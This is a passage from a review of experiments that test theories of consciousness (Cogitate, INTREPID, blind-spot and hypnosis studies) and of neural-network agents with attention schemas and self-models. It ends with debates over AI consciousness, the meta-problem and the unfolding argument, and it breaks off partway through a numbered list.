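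When the experiments are independent, these ratios multiply. After two successes and one failure, the first theory is ahead by only 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4, or about 1.02 to 1. A theorist who always says 0.8 must therefore be right about two times in three to keep level with a rival who always says 0.5. This discourages theorists from overstating their confidence, but it also means a vague theory can never fall far behind on a single result.

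Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, plan to score INTREPID in this way. Each of its experiments tests one theory more directly than the others. Proponents of the other theories usually need extra assumptions to predict anything, so they state their predictions with less confidence and lose less if they are wrong. Robinson and colleagues therefore ask readers not to judge the theories until all the experiments are finished. Even then, the scores will depend partly on how well the theorists judged their own confidence, so a good theory could score badly because its proponents were overconfident.

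### Cogitate's first experiment

Cogitate used the simpler method, with pass and fail criteria for each prediction. Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Tononi, Boly and Koch represented integrated information theory. Planning began in 2018, and 256 people took part. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields with very precise timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

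Participants saw one clear picture at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a made-up letter, from the front or from one side. In some blocks participants watched for a particular face and a particular object, and in others for a particular letter and a particular made-up letter, so each kind of picture was irrelevant to the task in some blocks. Ferrante and colleagues concentrated on the irrelevant pictures to avoid mistaking activity related to the task for activity related to seeing. For fMRI and MEG, they refined their analysis on a third of the data and then ran the final tests on the rest.

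The theorists helped design the study but were supposed to stay out of data collection and analysis. However, the project's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients. This is a small flaw in that separation, because the website credits other people with the analyses.

The two sides had agreed on three questions:

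| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what people see? | Mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity | In prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and another when it disappears |
| Which areas act together? | Early visual areas and areas that prefer faces or objects, throughout | Areas that prefer faces or objects and prefrontal cortex, briefly |

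To answer the first question, the researchers trained computer programs to work out from brain activity what a person was seeing. With data from electrodes at the back of the brain, a program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy for about as long as the picture lasted. With data from prefrontal electrodes, it reached about 70 percent, for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The programs could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity, apart from a faint signal in the MEG data (35 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 33) that may have leaked from areas farther back. The researchers also could not tell from prefrontal activity which particular face or object someone was seeing. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back never improved the programs' accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

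In the test of duration, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. This met the agreed criterion, but the share was small, and only 8 of the 53 electrodes that preferred faces stayed active that long. The overall pattern of activity at the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects throughout, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. In prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A search with looser criteria found one electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted. The MEG data supported neither theory on duration.

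Neither theory's prediction held on the third question. Areas that prefer faces or objects synchronised with early visual areas, but only briefly and at low frequencies, whereas integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony at high frequencies. On the measure chosen in advance, the electrodes showed no link with prefrontal cortex in the period that workspace theorists had specified. Ferrante and colleagues then tried another measure, based on whether the strength of activity in two places rises and falls together, and found brief links with prefrontal cortex at about the right time. This is encouraging for workspace theory, but it is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after the planned one had failed.

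### How each side read the results

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the lack of a burst when the picture disappeared as the greatest challenge to workspace theory. Proponents of each theory have an answer to the challenge it faces.

Tononi, Boly and Koch think the results show that the back of the cortex is sufficient for experience. They attribute the missing synchrony to sparse coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suggest that small eye movements after the first half-second may have shifted the image onto different neurons, which could explain why both synchrony and information about the direction of the face faded. These explanations are reasonable, but the claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient goes beyond the data,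 because prefrontal cortex was also active and the researchers did not disable it.

The successes of integrated information theory on the first two questions are also less impressive than they look. In the lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) points out that neurons at the back of the brain respond selectively to pictures even under general anaesthesia. He says that any physiologist would have expected them to respond for as long as a picture is there, and that the experiment did not test the theory's mathematics. Integrated information theorists reply that anaesthesia breaks down the integration that experience depends on. If so, activity that lasts as long as the picture is not enough to confirm the theory, because it could occur without that integration.

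Dehaene defends his theory by arguing that a burst should follow the disappearance of a picture only if the person consciously notices it disappear. Perhaps participants became aware of each picture briefly and then thought about something else. The protocol published in 2023 includes this condition, so he did not invent it afterwards. But under the agreed criteria, a missing second burst counted against the theory, and the design relied on the assumption, which Dehaene now calls naive, that people consciously see a clear picture for as long as it is in front of them.

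He and several colleagues have since tested it. People respond more slowly to one thing while they are still processing another, a delay called the psychological refractory period. In two experiments described in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, participants had to respond to sounds played when a picture appeared or disappeared. The appearance of a picture slowed their responses even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. Information about the pictures in prefrontal recordings followed a similar course.

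This is good evidence that a picture occupies a central stage of processing only briefly. It is evidence about experience only if experience ends when that stage becomes free. Someone who answers a question about dinner while looking at a painting would normally say that she saw the painting the whole time. Block could accept all the measurements and say that she experienced the painting without accessing it. An illusionist could also accept them and say that her brain represented the painting as continuously present, or was ready to do so whenever she checked.

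### What Cogitate implies for other theories

Ferrante and colleagues think the results also challenge higher-order theories in which prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience. If a person sees that a face is turned to the left, a rich higher-order representation in prefrontal cortex should include the direction. But the electrodes in this study recorded from large groups of neurons. Dehaene cites recordings from individual prefrontal neurons in monkeys that showed which of 10 to 15 pictures an animal was looking at, even when the pictures changed every tenth of a second and the animal did not have to report anything. The missing details may therefore be present in human prefrontal cortex on a finer scale.

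The challenge does not apply to sparse theories such as Lau's and Fleming's, because in these theories visual areas represent the details. But the experiment does not support them either, because participants saw everything they were shown. Finding a signal that marks a perception as real or present requires comparing trials on which people see something with trials on which they do not.

The same limitation applies to recurrent processing theory. Lamme would expect the contents of experience to be represented mainly at the back of the brain, but so would many of his opponents. The measures of synchrony did not isolate feedback from higher to lower visual areas. Because participants could have reported any of the pictures, the experiment also did not test his most distinctive claim, that feedback produces experience even when the person cannot report it.

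### Seen and unseen shapes in a video game

Cogitate's second experiment compares seeing with not seeing. Participants played an absorbing video game while faces or objects appeared in the background. According to the Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, researchers wanted people to miss pictures that were clear and on screen for a fairly long time, so that a degraded picture could not explain the difference between seeing and not seeing.

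On a third of trials, the game stopped half a second after the picture appeared, and participants were asked whether they had just seen anything. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a conference report on the MEG and scalp recordings, describes a wave at about 220 to 270 milliseconds when people had seen the picture, followed by activity at the front and back of the head from about 320 to 550 milliseconds. The P3b, which workspace theorists once favoured as the signature of consciousness, appeared only at about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, after the question had been asked.

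The researchers then trained a program to tell seen from unseen trials and used it to label the trials without a question. The two earlier effects appeared again on trials labelled "seen", but the P3b did not. The return of the two effects is less informative than the absence of the P3b, because the program sorted trials by their brain activity, so those it labelled "seen" were bound to resemble the trials on which people had reported seeing. The absence of the P3b also agrees with earlier studies that did not ask for reports.

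Dehaene now accepts that the P3b is not a universal sign of conscious access. He instead makes a broader prediction that activity should jump suddenly to a brief stable state, with some involvement of prefrontal cortex. In a 2024 masking experiment that he cites, Michael Cohen and colleagues found such a jump 200 to 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, even when nobody had to report it. But recurrent processing theorists can explain an early wave at the back of the head equally well. The full results of Cogitate's second experiment, including fMRI, should show whether prefrontal cortex also distinguishes seen from unseen pictures when nobody is asked about them.

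### Switching off prefrontal cortex in animals

Recordings alone cannot show whether prefrontal cortex is necessary. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to interfere with it directly in macaques and mice. The animals will see or hear clear stimuli and respond to some of them, while fine probes record from individual neurons. On some trials the researchers will stimulate a monkey's prefrontal cortex with an electric current, or silence a mouse's by using light to control genetically modified neurons.

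Workspace theorists predict that silencing prefrontal cortex will alter the information about the stimulus in parietal cortex, farther back in the brain, and, in mice, reduce it. Integrated information theorists predict that researchers will still be able to decode the stimulus from parietal or sensory areas. Both predictions could easily be right. If silencing lowered a decoding program's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent in mice, the workspace prediction would hold because accuracy fell, and the rival prediction would hold because accuracy stayed above chance. Only a near-total loss of information, or no change at all, would clearly separate the theories.

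Workspace theory's predictions about timing have also changed since Cogitate. Its proponents now only weakly predict a burst when the stimulus disappears, and would not count a missing burst as a failure. They previously proposed that information persists silently between bursts, but now predict "active and sustained maintenance" for as long as the animal is conscious of the stimulus. Theorists should revise predictions that fail, but this revised version is harder to refute, because if a prefrontal signal fades while the stimulus is still there, they can say that the animal stopped being conscious of it.

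The study also depends on the assumption that macaques and mice consciously perceive clear stimuli. Gibbons and colleagues cite evidence for this, but some higher-order theorists would want to know whether a mouse represents its own perceptions before accepting a result from mice as evidence about experience.

### Colour at the edge and changes nobody notices

The project on first-order and higher-order theories sets Lamme's recurrent processing theory against Lau's perceptual reality monitoring and Brown's HOROR. In one of its two experiments, Rachel Denison and Megan Peters are studying subjective inflation at the edge of vision. They match how well people perform, then ask whether activity in visual cortex still follows what people say they see.

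If the edge of a scene looks more colourful than expected from activity in visual cortex, something else must be adding the colour, which is a problem for first-order theorists. If this inflation doesn't occur, higher-order theorists lose one of their arguments. Block, a co-leader of the project, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) that the behavioural results show inflation. Biyu He, the project's director, describes the early results as "weakly supporting the higher-order theory" but not conclusive.

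Block's concession is notable because it goes against his own side, though earlier experiments found that inflation varies with the task. The brain imaging matters more, because Lamme could accept inflation and place it in the visual system if visual cortex responded more strongly to the edge of the scene than the person's performance suggests. Only inflation without any matching change in visual cortex would count strongly against him, and even then he could question whether fMRI is sensitive enough to detect the relevant feedback.

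The other experiment, led by He and Jan Brascamp, uses slow change blindness. People rarely notice when a large part of a picture changes colour over many seconds, although nothing interrupts their view. The researchers hope to separate what people experience from prefrontal activity, which would count against higher-order theories, whereas finding that the two cannot be separated would count against first-order theories.

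Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, studied what people retain in these cases. Online participants watched a 20-second video in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds. As soon as the video ended, a cover hid that area and a spoken word told them which part of the scene to recall. They then saw a comparison picture and said whether the area was the same colour as just before it was covered. A plain grey cover left brief visual memories largely intact, while a detailed cartoon disrupted them. After 100 practice trials with still pictures, each person did this only once, because anyone who knew about the slow change would look for it.

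In three experiments, people who had missed the change seemed to have two kinds of memory. One was a precise but fragile record of the most recent colours. The other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing the two memories might not have revealed the change, so a failure to compare them may not explain why people missed it.

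Block suggests that people see the changing colour but do not conceptualise it well enough to compare one moment with another. The precise memory fits his view that they see it, but its fragility might explain their failure without reference to concepts. A higher-order theorist can say that the memory was unconscious until the cue drew attention to it.

The same disagreement will affect the brain imaging. If visual activity follows the colour while prefrontal activity stays constant, Block will say that the experience changed without a prefrontal change. Brown can reply that the experience did not change if the person noticed nothing. Lau can reply that his theory never required prefrontal cortex to represent the colour. To settle the matter, the researchers need a way to detect a change in how the picture looked to the person without relying on her noticing it.

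### Looking at a spot that has vanished

Friston and Hohwy's side contributed the INTREPID experiment on active inference. According to their theory, the content of consciousness can change only if a person actively samples the world, for instance by moving their eyes or shifting attention. Robinson and colleagues test the weaker prediction that active sampling should make such changes happen sooner.

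The experiment uses motion-induced blindness. A participant watches a stationary spot on a moving background and presses a button when the spot seems to vanish. In the active condition, she then looks at the place where she last saw it. In the passive condition, she keeps her eyes still while the whole display moves according to a recording of an earlier eye movement, so that the image shifts across her retina in the same way. In both conditions, she presses a button when the spot reappears.

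Friston's side predicts that the spot will reappear sooner when she moves her eyes herself. If it reappears at the same time or later, that would be strong evidence against the theory. In a second version, the spot disappears from the display just as it nears the centre of her vision, timed so that she should not see it in the passive condition. The theory predicts that she will sometimes still see it when she moves her eyes herself.

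Proponents of the other two theories are less confident, and expect either no difference or one in the same direction. The predicted result would therefore favour active inference only modestly. If, for illustration, Friston's side gave that result a probability of 0.9 and a rival gave it 0.6, observing it would favour active inference by 1.5 to 1, while failing to observe it would favour the rival by 4 to 1.

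A success would also need careful interpretation. People usually attend to a place before they look at it, so the spot might reappear sooner because of attention, which other theories can accommodate. The researchers will record pupil size, heart activity and tiny eye movements to check for differences in arousal and attention. But active inference treats directing attention as a kind of action, and a person who keeps her eyes still is deciding where to attend, so it is hard to say what a purely passive condition would be. The experiment therefore compares more action with less, and cannot show whether experience could change without any action.

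Robinson and colleagues suggest that action gives perception its first-person perspective. This makes their experiment relevant to subjectivity, although it measures only when a spot reappears. A clear advantage for self-made movements would show that acting affects what enters experience, but not that it gives experience a first-person perspective, since participants presumably have one in the passive condition too.

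### Space around the blind spot

Another part of INTREPID tests integrated information theory more directly. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. The part of primary visual cortex that represents this region gets no direct input from that eye, yet people do not notice a hole when they close the other eye. According to integrated information theory, space feels extended because of the grid-like connections among neurons in visual cortex. If the connections for the blind spot are different, or less cortex represents it, the space there should feel different too.

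Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, will ask people to compare distances between dots, the sizes of circles and the curvature of moving paths. Coloured glasses will let them show the shapes to one eye at a time. Some shapes will span, surround or pass near one eye's blind spot, and others will appear in the same places to the other eye, which can see there. The shapes will stay more than one degree of visual angle from the edge of the blind spot to minimise the effect of the brain filling in missing detail on the results. Each of the three tasks will have 32 participants.

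Integrated information theorists expect a bias in judgements of distance across the blind spot, perhaps with distances seeming shorter. Active inference theorists expect these judgements to be more variable but not biased, because the brain's model of space makes up for the missing input. Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism also allows the rest of the visual field to compensate, but he would not be surprised by a small bias. A large bias would clearly favour integrated information theory, while a small one would hardly distinguish it from Pennartz's theory. Earlier studies of distances across the blind spot found little or no distortion, so a large bias is unlikely.

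If there is no bias, integrated information theorists could say that the sideways connections among these neurons are more normal than they had assumed. They could also say that people have learned to correct their judgements without any change in how the space feels. The second reply would weaken their case more, because if judgements of distance do not reveal how space feels, a positive result would not support the theory either.

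This study comes closer than most in the five projects to testing an explanation of what an experience is like, not just when it occurs. The spatial layout of experience is also part of having a point of view. But a small distortion on one side of a scene would leave the viewer at its centre, and the scene would still seem present to her.

### Making a red apple look green

Fleming and Cleeremans lead ETHOS but are not running the experiments, because their own higher-order theories are among those being tested. The researchers plan to set part of the data aside and check their results on it.

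Denison and Peters will use adaptation, the change in perception that follows prolonged exposure to a stimulus, to distinguish rich theories from sparse ones. Dijkstra and Jorge Morales will use brain imaging to study how the brain distinguishes perception from imagination. The imaging work matters most for the disagreement between Lau and Fleming about what the higher-order signal marks.

Zoltan Dienes will use hypnosis to test whether a higher-order representation can misrepresent what the visual system registers. Templeton World Charity Foundation quotes Fleming's example of a person hypnotised to think that a red apple is green. If she sees green because a higher-order representation has changed, this would support rich theories that allow misrepresentation.

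If her visual areas continue to represent red while she sincerely reports seeing green, sparse theorists will have trouble explaining where the green comes from. But suggestion might change the visual areas themselves, and then every theory in the project could explain her report. She might also say "green" because she knows what the hypnotist expects, without any change in how the apple looks to her. Dienes would need to combine brain recordings with a test she cannot easily pass by going along with the suggestion, such as matching the apple to a range of similar colours.

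Researchers could extend this method from experienced colour to the sense that an experience is one's own. They might suggest to highly hypnotisable people that a touch they feel belongs to someone else, then check whether activity in the brain areas that process touch stays the same. If it did, the researchers could compare two experiences that have closely matched sensory signals but differ in whether they seem to be the person's own.

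## Artificial agents built to test the theories

In an artificial agent, a researcher can record every connection, set the output of one component to zero and see which abilities fail. Nobody can remove the self-model from a person's brain and leave everything else as it was. A stroke destroys whatever tissue it reaches, and the brain rewires itself afterwards. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, gives this difference as a reason for building theories of consciousness into software. Phua adds that many earlier attempts only named part of a network, such as a feedback loop, after a theory, without checking whether the network needed that part.

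Researchers can check this in two ways. They can remove the component after training, and if performance drops, the agent had come to depend on it. They can also train an agent without the component from the start, and if it does badly, it could not easily learn to manage another way.

### Catching a ball with an attention schema

Wilterson and Graziano (2021) made both comparisons in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*. Their agent was a small neural network that played catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball fell one row at a time for ten steps, first diagonally and then, from an unpredictable point, straight down, and the agent had to move a paddle under it. The ball was a black pixel, but at every step each other pixel had a 50% chance of turning black, except inside a movable "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels, which was free of this noise. The spotlight started on the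 ball, and the agent had to keep it there.

The attention schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was and contained no information about the ball. At each step, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 for missing it. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents with different random starting connections on 150,000 games each.

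Agents with the schema kept the spotlight on the ball for about 8.5 of the ten steps (a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5) and caught roughly 70 percent of the balls (a catching score of about 0.8). Both scores fell sharply when Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema in trained agents. Agents that never had a schema kept the spotlight on the ball for only about 5.4 steps in ten (a tracking score of about 0.4). A clear patch in the noisy picture shows roughly where the spotlight is, so these agents could in principle have tracked the ball without a schema, but they learned to do so only to a small extent.

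So knowing where its attention is can greatly help an agent control it. But Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent this knowledge, and it was always correct, so their experiment could not show that a learning system would build a schema for itself. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* describes a follow-up that comes closer to showing this. The second grid now held a black square that the agent could move independently of its spotlight, and the agent was given no instruction about what the square was for.

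| Agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a ready-made schema | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The square's position carried information about the spotlight's position, although the agent did not simply make the square copy the spotlight. A separate network could identify the spotlight's exact position 60 percent of the time from the picture alone and 81 percent of the time from the picture and the square together. This partial information was evidently enough, since the ready-made schema gave no clear advantage.

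The square mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. With no noise, the agent can see the ball anywhere, and if every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight is obvious. An agent therefore seems to need a schema mainly when it is hard to tell where its attention is. But these agents had a lot of help developing one. The square was the same size as the spotlight and started each game in the same place, and even when it moved at random, the separate network could use it to locate the spotlight 40 percent of the time. There was also only one agent for each level of noise.

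### Reading another agent's attention

Graziano thinks people also use the attention schema to understand one another. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested this idea with transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots. In a transformer, "attention" consists of scores that set how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. The schema was an added component that learned to predict the network's own attention.

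The networks first learned to sort photographs, for example golf balls from garbage trucks. Each then learned to tell real records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Judged network has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

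An attention schema made a network somewhat better at judging other networks and much easier for them to judge. It did not improve the sorting of photographs, even when the networks had to learn a second sorting task, so added complexity probably doesn't explain the improvement in judging. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict its own attention also makes that attention more regular. They cite an experiment by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks trained to predict their own internal states became simpler.

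Another possible explanation is that the networks with a schema could also switch off some of their attention scores, which left zeros in the records of their attention. Scrambling may be easier to notice in a pattern full of zeros, whether or not the network that produced it had learned to predict its own attention. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison network that switches scores off without predicting them.

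Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour a picture together. On each turn, each network chose pixels without knowing the other's choice. They shared a reward that rose with each newly coloured pixel and fell when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network *without* a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner better than its partner could predict it.

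Being predictable is useful to anyone who has to cooperate, though less so when competing. But attention schema theorists have mostly written about how a schema helps the observer, and the networks offer only modest evidence of that benefit.

### Removing a self-model

Phua built agents based on workspace and higher-order theories and then damaged them. In the first experiment, an agent moved around a small grid world, saw a faint cue of one of two kinds, and went to one of two zones to indicate which it had seen. On half of the trials it also gave a confidence rating between 0 and 1, and any rating above 0.5 counted as a bet on its answer. The agent had a workspace with four memory slots. It also had a self-model, which compressed information about the workspace, the agent's other internal activity and its intended action. Phua trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's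 own answer would be right.

When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros in 20 trained agents, average accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 percent, but confidence stopped tracking accuracy. The probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an error fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level expected by chance. Phua compares this result to blindsight.

The wiring largely guaranteed this result. The agent's actions depended directly on the workspace, so removing the self-model could hardly affect them. The confidence output received information only from the self-model, so without it the agent gave nearly the same rating, about 0.54, on every trial, and a constant rating can't track anything. Zeroing any other component in that position would have had the same effect, whatever it represented. The comparison with blindsight is also loose, because a rating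 of 0.54 counts as a bet and the damaged agent would therefore bet on almost every answer, whereas a patient with blindsight says she is only guessing.

A better test of higher-order theory would give the confidence output a second input, directly from the workspace. If trained agents still relied on the self-model, that would suggest representing one's own state is a good way to judge one's accuracy. Phua's results give only hints about this. The self-model predicted errors about 5 percent better than a standard method of compressing data, but in one agent whose self-model had failed, a simple readout of the workspace did better.

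Phua's second experiment has a similar limitation. Agents had to remember two cues, and information about the cues could reach their actions only through the workspace. They reported both cues correctly on 99.5 percent of trials with four workspace slots, 28.1 percent with two and none with zero. The result with zero slots was inevitable because no information about the cues could reach the agents' actions.

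The results that the agents' wiring did not determine in advance are more informative. When Phua added noise to the workspace, agents that had only a workspace fell to 75 percent accuracy once the noise was about 4 percent as large as the signal. Agents that also had a self-model stayed above 75 percent with noise half as large as the signal. These agents were just as robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let their actions bypass it, so their robustness must come from some other part of their design or training. Researchers who could only record the agents' activity might easily have attributed it to the self-model.

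Phua also tried a measure related to integrated information theory. In people, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is more complex when they are conscious than when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua's version of this measure was lower in agents with a workspace (0.33) than in the simplest agents, which had neither a workspace nor a memory (0.84). This shows that a measure that works in human brains can behave quite differently in an artificial network, but it does not count against integrated information theory, because Phua did not calculate Φ.

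### From agents to brains

Agents like these can show that a mechanism is enough for some function, or makes the function easier to learn. Aeroplanes likewise show that propellers and fixed wings are enough for flight, but birds have neither. Wilterson and Graziano suggest that the brain may have evolved an attention schema for the same benefit it gave their agent. This inference is reasonable if brains face the same problem and have few other ways to solve it, but the agents alone cannot establish either condition.

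The inference is stronger when a mechanism develops without being designed. That was partly true of the movable square, and also of the workspace that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude. The inference is weaker when the agent's mechanism works differently from the brain's. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that attention in a transformer is very different from attention in a person, but they argue that in both cases some information gains more influence over behaviour, so a model that predicts attention should be useful. This is a good reason to expect such a model to help people, but it does not show whether people have one.

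Agents can still suggest experiments on people. If an attention schema matters most when it is hard to tell where attention is, then losing awareness of a cue should harm people's control of attention most in scenes with few other clues about where they are attending. Experimenters could test this by varying the background in masking experiments like the one by Webb, Kean and Graziano.

### From agents to experience

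Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the experiments concern only access consciousness. Few people would disagree that the agents are not conscious, but this is an assumption, since none of the measurements could have shown whether they had experiences. A higher-order theorist who accepts it has to explain what the self-model lacks. One explanation is that the self-model represents only how likely an answer is to be right, whereas Rosenthal's theory requires a thought about being in a particular state, such as seeing red.

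In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi, three theorists who disagree about much else, argued that no such addition is likely to be enough. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026), they conclude that AI running on silicon is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. As Fleming (2026) summarises in *Unconscious by default?*, they distinguish intelligence from consciousness, question whether running the right computation is enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

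In his reply to the first argument, Fleming objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers anything a cognitive scientist could measure. For example, matching confidence to accuracy is something an agent does, so under this definition it is further evidence of intelligence. The same would be true of any other ability, however closely it resembled what accompanies consciousness in people. Fleming concludes that Seth and colleagues have ruled out AI consciousness by argument before anyone does an experiment.

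Fleming points out that research on humans, by contrast, has linked consciousness to particular functions, including global availability, metacognition and agency, by comparing conscious with unconscious processing. He and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argue that whether these functions depend on biological detail is an empirical question. Planning or imagination might also need some overlooked feature of living brains, so Fleming finds it arbitrary to suspect this of consciousness alone. He adds that engineers might one day reproduce such a feature in silicon.

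Fleming agrees with Seth and colleagues that fluent language misleads people. They point out that nobody is tempted to attribute feelings to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But Fleming expects further testing to expose imitations, as when a program that plays chess well fails badly on a board with one extra row. By that standard, an agent shows only weak evidence of metacognition if its confidence tracks its accuracy only on the task it was trained for.

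Fleming is right that a definition cannot settle the matter, but his objection does not apply to the other two arguments. In Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware, so a program on an ordinary computer would not become conscious by gaining a self-model or a workspace. This conclusion follows from a theory with other testable predictions, not from a definition of intelligence. It also means that researchers cannot test the theory by watching what such a program does.

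The evidence Fleming relies on also has a gap, because all of it comes from people, who are already conscious. It may show which functions accompany a conscious perception in a human brain without showing that the same functions would produce experience in something else. For a realist, whether they would is the main question. An illusionist will see no gap, provided the functions include everything that makes people judge that they have experience.

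*From cacophony to hierarchy* shows how much depends on such assumptions. It separates five levels at which consciousness might be determined: behaviour, computation, the system's internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. In its illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how someone reads the evidence and which levels they think matter. Because zeroing a self-model gives information about computation, someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living body would learn almost nothing about experience from it.

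Artificial agents could help more with the meta-problem, because the meta-problem is to explain behaviour. According to Graziano, a machine with the right attention schema and access to language would claim to have an intangible awareness. None of the agents with a schema described here could use language. Today's chatbots can, but they learned to talk about experience from human writing, so their claims are a poor test. Researchers would have to train an agent with a schema on language that never mentions experience, ask it about its own attention, and compare its answers with those of a similar agent without a schema. If only the agent with the schema described something without parts or a definite location, that would directly support Graziano's explanation of why people say such things. If the schema made no difference to the answers, that would count against his explanation, even if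 a schema helps agents with tasks such as catching a ball.

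## Arguments about whether the theories can be tested

Training an agent on language that never mentions experience, then asking it to describe its own attention, would test how well Graziano's theory explains what people say about themselves. David Chalmers thinks theories that treat experience as real should face a similar test.

### The meta-problem as a test

Chalmers reasons roughly as follows:

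1. If experience is real, people's judgements about it reflect what it is like and are not correct by luck.
2. The mechanism that produces experience should therefore play a central part in producing those judgements.
3. So anyone who claims that a particular mechanism produces experience has to explain how it helps to bring the judgements about.

These judgements include the ones that give rise to the meta-problem, such as the judgement that no account of the brain could explain the experience of red. Chalmers doesn't expect the mechanism to explain them by itself, since introspection presumably needs machinery of its own. In the Arrow B argument, Graziano wants to know how a feeling could affect neurons. Chalmers asks only about the mechanism, so even a dualist can take his test.

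Higher-order theorists can already meet part of the challenge, because a person who reports a mental state must represent it in some way. But Chalmers repeats Goldman's worry that to report that a state is *conscious*, a person seems to need a further thought about the higher-order thought. It is also unclear why having such thoughts would leave her puzzled. Weisberg and Rosenthal have an answer to this, since in their account an unconscious, simplified higher-order state makes red seem impossible to describe. In Lau's theory, a mark that a signal is real might explain why someone is so sure the apple is there, but not why she finds her experience of it mysterious.

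Attention schema theory does best on Chalmers's challenge because Graziano worked backwards from what people say about experience. But Chalmers aimed the challenge at theories on which experience is real, and Graziano thinks there is only attention and an incomplete model of attention. He instead needs a complete explanation of people's judgements about experience, and he still has to say why an incomplete model should seem irreducible.

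Predictive theories fare differently on this test. Clark, Friston and Wilkinson wrote their account of qualia to explain why people find qualia puzzling. Whyte and colleagues' theory passes the easier part of the test almost automatically, because they identified conscious contents by looking for the estimates that drive reports. Seth's theory, which is based on regulation of the body, and Laukkonen's, which is based on a loop that represents how the brain weighs its own signals, have no such built-in connection to reports. Laukkonen's loop could plausibly contribute to a judgement like "I am aware", but nobody has shown that people would judge differently without it.

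In workspace theory, people can report only what the workspace makes available, so the workspace has an obvious role in reports. However, broadcasting does not explain why people find the workspace's contents puzzling. Dehaene could try to explain this through self-monitoring, but then broadcasting would not provide most of the explanation.

Integrated information theory has the most trouble. According to the theory, any system with high Φ could have a computer simulation with zero Φ. The simulation would have the same intuition that its experience is hard to explain and would report it just as firmly, so integration seems inessential to such reports. A proponent can reply that integrated tissue does cause the reports in human brains, even if something else would cause them in a simulation, just as a spring drives the hands of a mechanical clock even though a battery could drive them. Chalmers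 thinks this reply might work for theories that tie experience to biology, but finds it far from obvious that high Φ causes reports even in brains.

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, objects that each main position on the hard problem has its own explanation of why people are puzzled, and that nobody can tell which explanation is correct. If so, passing the test does not favour realism over illusionism. The test can still help researchers choose between mechanisms. If people kept making exactly the same judgements after a proposed mechanism stopped working, a realist would have good reason to look for another one.

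### Replacing feedback with a longer chain

The simulation without Φ is one case of a more general argument. A small circuit with feedback can track whether the number of flashes so far is odd by combining each new signal with its own last output. If flashes come at the first, third and fourth of four moments, its outputs are odd, odd, even, odd. Four copies of the circuit in a row can reach the same final output without feedback. Each copy handles one moment and passes its result to the next, and no signal goes back to an earlier copy. This system has to be larger, since a thousand moments would take a thousand copies.

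Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call this unfolding and build an argument on it:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
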